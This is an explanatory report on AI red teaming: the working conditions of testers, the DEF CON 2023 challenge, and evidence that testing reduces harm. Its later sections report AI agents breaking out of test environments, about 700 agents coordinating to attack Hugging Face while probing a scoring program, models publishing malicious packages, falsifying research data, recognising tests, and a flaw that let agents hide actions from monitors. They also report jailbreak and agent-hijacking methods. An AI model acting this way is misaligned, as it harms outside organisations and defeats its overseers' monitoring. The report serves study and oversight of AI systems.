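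Companies bring in outside experts to fill some of these gaps. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, though Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that handle abuse on online platforms. Some are paid a fee, while others get free use of the model, a line on their CV or the prospect of a job. An academic who had worked for several companies told Singh and colleagues that she learned something from each model and thought the arrangement largely fair. She added that she didn't need the money, and that temporary work without benefits looks different to someone who does.

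Experts usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which lets the company show them unfinished work but can also deprive it of information it is paying for. Contractors told Singh and colleagues that they often didn't tell the company about safety problems they already knew of, because writing about those problems later might then breach the agreement.

Crowdworkers and volunteers cost less, and they use a chatbot more like the public does. But workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry, and Anthropic found that some of its crowdworkers reused one template again and again. Volunteers need a lot of organising, and Anthropic has observed that their findings tend to cover general types of harm without examining any dangerous one in depth. One company in the study by Ren and colleagues recruited particularly aggressive AI users, whom it called "high-quality users", and placed them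 among its professional testers with instructions to cause disruption.

Companies and event organisers also look for people who know a harm first-hand. A researcher and artist told Singh and colleagues that developers keep asking people who work on online gender-based violence to test their systems. These testers will think of attacks that an engineer wouldn't, such as the ways an abusive ex-partner might use an image generator. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking members of marginalised groups to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative, especially when the company offers little in return. A company can hire people from these groups as testers, but it may be tempted to give the work to the few it already employs, on top of their normal jobs.

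### The comparison with content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues think that red teaming is repeating the history of content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform should remove. They argue by analogy, which is useful because researchers have studied moderators for years and have only just started studying red teamers. All four work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells generative AI and runs its own red team. They say their essay doesn't report an empirical study or draw on inside information from Microsoft.

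Moderators and red teamers work from very similar lists of harms, including hate speech, harassment, graphic violence, terrorism, child abuse, self-harm and misinformation. In both industries, companies first learned about many of these problems from angry users and journalists, then made the judgments themselves, in private. Early social media moderators followed a rule of thumb, "Feel bad? Take it down", and often underestimated harms to women, racial minorities and gay or transgender people. OpenAI said that in its work on GPT-4 it started with a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest, tested those areas and adjusted. This is a sensible approach, but the hypothesis will leave out any harm that nobody at the company suspects.

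Social media companies moved content moderation from their own staff to contractors, often in poorer countries, and Gillespie and colleagues see the same shift beginning in red teaming. Once a company has split a job into small tasks and sent them to a scattered workforce, tracing who did what is hard, and enforcing anyone's rights is harder still. Smaller AI companies that can't afford a red team may buy the service from specialist firms, which adds another layer of outsourcing.

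There is little evidence about pay at these vendors, and most of it concerns related work. Singh and colleagues cite a TIME investigation from January 2023 into Kenyan workers who earned about $2 an hour helping to make ChatGPT safer. Those workers labelled data and didn't attack the model. Singh and colleagues also cite 2023 reporting that Scale AI paid very different rates for training models in different languages. A full year at $2 an hour comes to about $4,000, less than a hundredth of the top salary that METR has advertised. The jobs differ, but both count as AI safety work, and a red team can include people from either end of that pay range. Without comparable figures from 2025 or 2026, it is hard to tell whether conditions for the lowest-paid workers have improved.

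Unlike content moderators, who judge posts that other people have written, red teamers have to come up with the abuse themselves. Their work can also have a wider effect than removing a single post, because a company that retrains a model on their findings changes the answers that millions of people get. If the judgments of a small group of employees were a problem on social media, they matter at least as much in red teaming.

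### Inside seventeen red teamers' jobs

Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, wrote that few if any researchers had studied red teaming itself, partly because confidentiality agreements keep it hidden. They proposed a workshop on the subject, whose organisers included the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, a researcher who led red teaming at OpenAI, and three of the four people who wrote the content moderation essay. The field's critics and practitioners therefore overlap more than the tone of the debate might suggest.

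Ren and colleagues, from Syracuse University, supplied some of the missing evidence by interviewing 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including company staff, outsourced testers, university researchers and an outside expert on crisis management. They tagged each passage of the transcripts by theme and looked for patterns. The participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers found the first participants through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat and asked them to suggest others, so the sample can't show how common their experiences are. Participants described how red teaming can go wrong inside an organisation in more detail than most companies would volunteer.

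One cause was timing. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. A serious finding that late means delay. On the fifth day of one exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win. Another participant's team tested weather-forecasting software and found a back door that let them switch off its sensors. They also generated fake disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might make good promotional material for social media. When the managers understood that the flaw lay in the system's basic design and that the defenders couldn't repair it, they ordered the attacks to stop.

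Other organisations did only what their regulators required. An expert who tested a government chatbot started from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the chatbot to use them. At a social media company, a four-person team divided a similar list among themselves and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said her company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after somebody else and a very safe product would annoy customers. The lists of sensitive terms reflect Chinese rules on speech, so this part of the study is harder to apply elsewhere. But a manager could reason the way the engineer described in any country where regulators punish only the worst offender.

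Ren and colleagues call red teaming "marginalized labor". Red teams were usually smaller and more junior than the teams they tested. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another, the red team was four part-time interns. A junior tester who finds a fundamental flaw has to tell more senior people that their product isn't ready, and may need a reference from one of them.

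The study also describes how one company gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who found the work distressing left or moved to other tasks, and managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to quit. Most of this account comes from one of the two women in the sample, so it doesn't establish a trend. However, it matches earlier research, reviewed by Ren and colleagues, on companies that treat AI ethics as a low-status chore and give it to women and minorities.

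### The psychological cost

To test whether a model will help someone groom children, a red teamer has to imagine wanting to groom a child, invent a plan, type it in and read the result closely enough to judge it. Gillespie and colleagues argue that this differs from moderators' experience because the red teamer is a participant. One red teamer said that the more sinister your imagination, the better your work. Psychologists call the distress of acting against one's own moral code "moral injury", and a red teamer may act that way for hours at a time, even though the purpose is good and nobody gets hurt.

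Nobody knows how often this does lasting damage. The evidence on moderators is strong and includes documented cases of post-traumatic stress disorder and lawsuits against employers. Gillespie and colleagues cite one study that found red teamers face psychological challenges similar to those of moderators and data labellers. Red teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues consistently reported that their employers gave them little or no help with distressing material. One said that everybody had to look after their own mental health, and another described long sessions of labelling harmful content as mentally exhausting. But experiences vary with the task. Someone who tests whether a model will write insecure code may never see anything upsetting, and one interviewee found the work very meaningful.

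*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper about protecting red teamers' mental health, borrows remedies from other professions that involve playing a part. It recommends "de-roling", a routine for stepping out of a character when the session ends, along with presenting the work as a mission to protect the public and making the jobs less precarious. The paper calls for empirical research, so these are still proposals. Secure contracts cost money, so there is some danger that companies will only talk about the mission, which is free.

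Existing support often fails for ordinary reasons. A company may offer therapy, but staff may be afraid to take an hour off or worry about what a manager will think. Volunteers depend on whatever the organisers provide. The organisers of one public event cited the fact that nobody used the on-call therapists as evidence that the event had been safe, but Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help and not ask for it.

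Automated tools might one day protect people from some of this harmful content, but people have to label such content to train the tools. A participant in the study by Ren and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Gillespie and colleagues worry that, as tools take over most of the content, companies will spend less on the people who still handle the rest.

### Who writes the list of harms

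Organisers have to leave testers free to explore if they want to discover new harms, and give them a list if they want to check for known ones. Testers with open instructions may all attack the same obvious weakness and leave gaps elsewhere. A responsible AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a list of ten things that can go wrong is useful, but that people rely on it even when the organiser encourages them to look further. Another practitioner objected that telling workers which judgments to follow erases their own values. His objection is strongest when a company recruits people from many countries for their different views and then gives them all the same definition of harm.

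Singh and colleagues borrow a distinction between "consentive" risks, whose definition and danger people agree on, and "dissentive" risks, where they disagree. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't leak a customer's private data, but people disagree about whether a chatbot has represented a political dispute fairly, and more testing won't settle that disagreement. This gives companies a practical reason to concentrate on consentive risks, where a red team can report success or failure without causing a dispute.

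Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They studied three public events. Hackers and students attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a large annual computer security conference. State and local election officials joined AI experts at the AI Democracy Projects to compare five models' answers to questions about voting. The third event, in the historically Black Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red teaming with practical uses of AI, such as planning a business launch.

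All three let people outside the industry judge AI systems, but only systems that companies had already built. Participants could show that a model gave bad answers about voting, but they had no say in whether anyone should build a model for that purpose or what the developer trained it on. Singh and colleagues regard this as an imbalance of power. Companies can reasonably reply that it is difficult to test something that doesn't exist yet, and several practitioners in the study thought red teaming works best late in development, when the product and its uses are clear. But the public could take part in earlier decisions without red teaming, for instance by helping to choose which harms a developer should test for.

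Participants saw both benefits and drawbacks in these events. A student at the DEF CON event liked the idea of changing who has power over AI, but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data" while looking good. Another thought that systems would become safer as more people tried them. A participant in Tulsa said that many of those present were beginners who needed something simpler, and compared the day to giving caviar to a baby. Perhaps the most dependable benefit of such events is educational, since people who have made a chatbot give an absurd answer are less likely to believe its later ones.

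### The DEF CON challenge of 2023

The DEF CON event was the largest public exercise of its kind at the time. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran it in Las Vegas in August 2023 with White House support. The White House science office's own account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), calls it the first public red-teaming assessment of large language models. Much of the support came in kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI as the model developers and Scale AI as the builder of the testing platform.

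Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the eight models, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Each person averaged about eight conversations of about ten messages, enough to try an idea and vary it a few times but not to develop a difficult attack. The organisers had chosen 21 topics in advance and set out the challenges on a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. KQED reported from the event that contestants earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure or event, or to defame a celebrity, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

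Reports on what the contestants found seem to conflict. CyberScoop wrote that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, published the following year, says the 2,702 entries showed that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into inaccuracies. The difference may just be in what counts as a safety failure. The gaps were wide if false statements count, but the models did fairly well for 2023 if only broken rules do. False statements probably matter more to ordinary users, who can get one by asking an innocent question.

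Employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested, helped write the organisers' report. The report's writers said they had done their analysis independently, and they sent the report to their partners in government, companies and civil society for review before publishing it. The companies therefore saw the findings before the public did, though this doesn't mean that anybody softened them.

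The organisers shared the event's data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023). Humane Intelligence later published a set of the conversations for researchers to use, and in 2024 used it to set up a bounty programme. The next DEF CON challenge was harder. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single submission, explains that contestants had to find major flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model is supposed to do. This rewarded finding a pattern of failure, whereas the first event could reward a single lucky prompt.

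It is much harder to establish whether any of the eight developers changed a model because of the event. The White House endorsed red teaming by backing the event, and two months later the executive order made the method part of federal policy.

### Catastrophic and everyday harms

A company with a limited budget has to divide its effort between rare disasters, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, and harms that already happen every day. These include fake sexual images of real people, discrimination against job applicants, and chatbots that make a mental-health crisis worse. Gillespie and colleagues assert that many red-teaming efforts focus more on "ungrounded, existential risks" than on present concerns, though they give no count.

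Weedon, who has run red teaming at a games company, develops this criticism in her article on OpenAI's gpt-oss contest. She welcomes the contest as progress but objects that it left out sexual images of children, misinformation and the attachments some users form to chatbots, which can end tragically. OpenAI's accompanying paper on worst-case risks concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. Weedon agrees that stopping determined attackers from gaining dangerous abilities is important, but she argues that these hypothetical cases keep crowding out harms that are already happening. She asks what companies already know about and are choosing not to address.

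The contest is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It was limited to new flaws, and a company could leave everyday harms out of a contest and still spend heavily on them elsewhere. But Weedon also points out that OpenAI didn't make clear which problems it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company left a problem out because it had fixed it or because it hadn't.

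There is a good argument for putting disasters first. Suppose, for illustration, that a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. Suppose also that 500 million people use the model and that its bad advice kills one in a million of them each year, causing 500 deaths. On these figures, the rare attack deserves more attention. A company can also learn about everyday failures from complaints after release and correct the product, but it can't learn from an epidemic in time to prevent it. If the model is open-weight, like gpt-oss, the company can't recall it after release.

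The weakest part of this argument is its first number, the chance of an attack, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll falls to 100 and the priority reverses. The comparison also leaves out how much harm testing can prevent. The next month of work should go wherever it prevents the most harm, which may not be where the total harm is greatest. If ten teams are already testing for biological weapons and none for bad advice to people with eating disorders, an eleventh team would probably do more good on the second problem.

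Red teaming may also be better suited to disasters than to everyday harms. A tester can imitate a terrorist, but many everyday harms have no adversary to imitate. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users". An expert on auditing pointed out that a tester can show that an image generator draws every nurse as a white woman without learning whether anybody asks it for pictures of nurses. He wanted researchers to study real users after release, as well as red teaming. Intimate imagery is an exception, because a person who makes a fake nude of a classmate acts deliberately, and a red team can copy his methods.

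People who defend the emphasis on disasters can say that other teams are better placed to deal with everyday harms. Many companies have a trust and safety department that handles abuse reports, and a biologist hired to test for weapons would be of little use there. This is a fair reply if those teams exist and have the authority to change the product. The evidence from Ren and colleagues isn't encouraging, because the red teamers they interviewed rarely drew on research about users and gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. One company that makes an AI therapy app did better. When a user helping to test the app showed signs of distress, staff offered to talk in person and arranged for a human counsellor to take over.

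## The case that red teaming reduces harm

The company with the AI therapy app could see whom its test had helped, but most red teaming protects people less directly. Defenders of red teaming point out that flaws exist whether or not anyone tests for them, and that criminals will look for them. If a friendly tester finds a flaw first, the developer can usually repair it for every customer at once, because the model runs on computers the developer controls.

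OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) argues that red teaming reduces harm, citing the company's work with two government testers, CAISI in the United States and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It says that outside experts notice problems the company might miss, and that their work led to "meaningful improvements" in the security of very widely used systems. The benefits should also build up over time if a developer reruns old attacks on each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company did this with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

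UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. Governments and companies can use this delay, or "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for instance by repairing the software that attackers would target.

### From a finding to an avoided injury

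A red-team test prevents harm only if the tester finds a flaw that an attacker would have used, the developer fixes it, the fix keeps working, and the attacker doesn't switch to another trick or model.

Some invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose a product's flaws would lead to 100 injuries if nobody tested it. Testers find the flaws behind 60% of the injuries, and the developer fixes 80% of what they find. Of those fixes, 70% hold, and half of the attackers who run into a working fix give up. The share of harm avoided is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168, so testing prevents about 17 of the 100 injuries, even though three of the four rates are 60% or higher.

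The figures are multiplied together, so if any of them is zero, the result is zero. Raising the lowest figure can improve the result the most. If the developer fixed everything the testers found, the share avoided would rise only to 21%, but if every blocked attacker gave up, it would double to 34%. A company that wants to prevent injuries might therefore prevent more by making its rivals' models safer than by hiring more testers, though it has little commercial reason to help them.

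The benefit of red teaming should be measured by the injuries it prevents rather than the number of flaws it finds. Testers who find only a tenth of the flaws may still prevent most of the harm if attackers would have found the same tenth. But if they spend their time on ingenious attacks that no criminal would bother with, they may protect hardly anybody even if they report many flaws.

### Finding and fixing flaws

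In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had already arranged for people to attack it. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test the product and found seven universal exploits, which are attacks that work in many situations. A wider network of testers submitted another 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

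CAISI still found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the problem immediately and the company fixed it within one business day.

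This is about the strongest evidence available that red teaming leads to flaws being found and fixed, because the flaw was serious, outsiders found it, and customers were already using the product. The evidence for the repair is weaker because it comes from OpenAI. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, also credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details.

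The episode also raises the question of how much else the testers had missed. Two teams that work separately can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, or about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, or 80%. If both teams tried the same obvious tricks, the estimated total will be too low, because their lists will overlap more than they would by chance. Both of CAISI's vulnerabilities were new, which suggests that the earlier testers had missed a good deal, but two flaws are too few for a calculation.

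UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse lasted longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's team attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team attacked again. The two groups met roughly every week. The team filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. This arrangement has an advantage over a single test before release, because the people who broke the old version also attack the repaired one.

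In a pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says they found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. They also found a way for the company's coding agents to get around their restrictions and do anything the person running them could do. The researchers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, so up to a quarter of it could have escaped notice even if no agent exploited these flaws. They didn't get to recheck the repairs during the pilot.

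OpenAI told the two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in actual use. The nonprofits said they hadn't verified this, CNA reports. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so it might have closed some of the gaps anyway. The pilot is strong evidence that outsiders can find flaws inside a leading company, but much weaker evidence that the exercise got them fixed.

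Checking a repair matters because a developer can block the exact attack in a report and leave the underlying weakness in place. UK AISI had trouble doing this in 2026 with the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. Its testers built a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI gave them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times but that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also covers these tests. The obstacle was a configuration problem, which is an easy mistake to make, but it left the public without confirmation that the flaw had been fixed.

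### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system because a publicly known trick still worked, but they spent more than seven hours on the newer one and had to invent a trick. UK AISI estimates that the newer system took about 40 times as much effort, though it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

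In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls the number of hours a rough metric and attributes the improvement to companies' investment. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, although some people had expected more intelligent models to naturally become harder to trick. This partly supports the case for red teaming, because it means that safeguards improve when companies work on them. But the companies were also adding filters and new kinds of training, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from red teaming.

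Progress has also been uneven. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, jailbreaks for the same kind of request took from about half an hour to about five hours. Customers who read that a model has strong safeguards need to know which kinds of misuse those safeguards prevent.

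Seven hours is a day's work for one expert. That would probably deter an impulsive teenager, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but a well-funded group could put in that much work many times over. But these tests leave out the chance of getting caught. OpenAI switched off its account bans for UK AISI's testers. Late in their collaboration, finding a universal jailbreak took so many flagged attempts that OpenAI says a real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing.

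Anthropic has paid members of the public to attack its "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on a written set of rules about what a model may discuss. In a private bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but this early version refused too many harmless questions. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for about a week. Of 339 participants, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

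The two results are less contradictory than they look. When none of *n* people succeeds, a standard rule of thumb gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n* for the true success rate. For 183 people, that is 1.6%. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%, well within that limit, even before allowing for the differences between the two versions. A bounty that nobody wins shows a safeguard is hard to break, but a product with hundreds of millions of users will face far more than 183 attackers. UK AISI has also attacked Anthropic's classifiers, and Davies says his team found several attacks and worked with the company to fix them.

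Results from 2026 don't show a steady rise in the time needed to develop a jailbreak. The jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards took six hours, though this isn't directly comparable with the seven hours in the earlier test, which concerned biology. According to a summary by Penligent, a security vendor, of OpenAI's report on the next model, GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July launch. The testers developed some within hours, but they had far more inside information than an ordinary user would have.

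GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Such comparisons can favor the newer model because, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, the fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacking programs instructed to beat earlier models. To reduce this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that it hadn't used in training Astra. A prompt injection test by the contest company Gray Swan provides a partial outside check. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of attacks fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

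Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on its method. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes automated attacks that used 7,826 harmful requests against two Anthropic models. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked. Most successful attacks came from programs that adjusted the attack after each refusal. More generally, attackers who adapt to a particular defence still defeat most published defences.

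Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, the difficulty of an attack depends less on how many experts a criminal can hire and more on how soon the developer notices thousands of strange requests.

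### Attackers who switch to another model

Someone who wants help with a crime and is blocked by one model's strong filter can try another company's model. UK AISI has found that some recent systems are still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find. Open-weight models are even easier to misuse, because users can cheaply train away the refusals and turn off any separate filters.

An attacker who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one gives up some capability, but not for long. In 2026 UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If open-weight models can't be made safe, defenders now have perhaps half a year to prepare for new hacking skills before those skills reach open-weight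 models. The institute has also tested removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models, which might give defenders more time. This worked, but someone who wanted the ability back might be able to restore it with further training.

The buffer is one way to interpret the 50% in the worked example. Suppose a new ability would cause the same amount of harm every month, and a closed model's safeguards keep criminals from using it until an open-weight model has the same ability six months later. The safeguards then prevent half of the harm over the first year and a quarter over two years. The benefit is greater if defenders use the six months well, because the ability will do less damage when it spreads.

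Switching models matters much less for flaws like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who wants to read a particular person's email needs to hijack the assistant that person uses, so using a different model himself won't help. Once the flaw is fixed, he could still try ordinary phishing, but he has lost a method that worked about half the time. Red teaming is therefore more likely to prevent harm when it protects users from outsiders than when it tries to keep knowledge from users.

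### Holding back a release

A developer that decides not to release a model doesn't have to fix each of its flaws or hope that the fixes last. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so the decision is better evidence that tests can affect releases than statements about taking safety seriously are.

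How much harm the decision prevented is less clear. The tests were internal, and outsiders can't tell how much of the work was red teaming in the sense of deliberate attacks. They also don't know what OpenAI would have done if the results had been less worrying, since it was already under pressure after several incidents with its agents that summer. Shelving a public release also doesn't remove the risk from a model that staff still use inside the company.

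Bad test results don't always stop a release, and they shouldn't always. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a system card that described some bad behaviour. For example, in simulated hacking exercises run by UK AISI, Astra tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to people outside the exercise. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough and added monitoring for when customers use the model with tools. Whether that was the right decision depends on how well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour in real use, since a simulation could overstate or understate the risk.

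### Models that recognise a test

Researchers worry that AI models behave better when they recognize a test, as drivers slow down when they see a police car, and that test results could therefore make the models look safer than they are. They call this recognition evaluation awareness. They look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which sometimes includes a statement that the situation looks like a test.

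Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

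Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.1% and may think the problem is solved. They can't correct for this by counting how often the model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. In the worked example, if recognition hid half of the flaws, the share that testers find would fall from 60% to 30%, and the harm avoided would fall from 17% to about 8%.

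OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each taking over for the last step. Automated monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 cases and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have explained the difference. But when the researchers left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is a good check, but it relies on what the model writes down. According to the same system card, Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models and is better at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

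Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they don't exist, the exercise is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute is running further experiments to find out. UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a high score may reflect a loophole rather than skill.

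Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most when testers want to know what it would choose to do. It matters less for jailbreaks and hijacking, because dangerous instructions that a tester extracts are dangerous even if the model recognized the test. A successful attack is therefore more reliable evidence than a test that finds no problems.

### Harm caused by testing

A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation may do real damage. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that their tests had harmed outsiders. Most of these tests were capability evaluations, not red teaming in the strict sense, but red teams need the same kind of environment to test AI agents. Anyone who claims that testing prevents harm therefore has to subtract the harm it causes.

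In the largest incident, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the three outside investigators spent six days in total working at OpenAI.

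On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. UK AISI, a professional evaluator, also disclosed that during one of its own routine tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people's programs depend on. By then it had tightened the security of its tests, and it said more work remained.

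Some of this harm might have happened without the tests. An agent that breaks into a company during an evaluation might have done the same while working for a customer a few months later, when more copies were running and fewer people were watching. The incidents also led OpenAI to isolate its tests more strictly, extend its monitoring and build a new test that places a tempting target next to a nearly impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of these cases at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in such a narrow test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

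But tests can also create dangers that ordinary use doesn't. Evaluators choose extremely hard tasks, let the model keep trying after it fails, and may remove the safeguards that customers' versions have. For instance, OpenAI removed its cyber safeguards for the test with the planted target. These choices make sense for finding out the worst a model can do, provided that nothing can get out of the test environment. If a company accidentally breaks into somebody else's computers, people who never agreed to take part have to investigate and clean up, even if the agents stole nothing of value.

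### Counting injured people

CAISI counted vulnerabilities, UK AISI measured hours of effort, and OpenAI measured refusals. Using these figures to estimate how many people are injured requires an inference, which controlled studies and records of real incidents can each make more reliable.

A controlled study can show how much a model helps someone do something dangerous. UK AISI had people without a scientific background write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, a step in producing live virus. Some used leading AI models and others used only the internet. UK AISI reports that those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, to take a hypothetical figure, about 54% of the group with AI would have.

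The study shows that safeguards have something to prevent. Adding a third group that used a model with its safeguards on would show how much they prevent. If that group did no better than the people with only the internet, the safeguards would have cancelled out the model's help for this task. Even so, writing a feasible procedure is far from building a working weapon, and no ethical study can follow its participants to the point where someone is injured.

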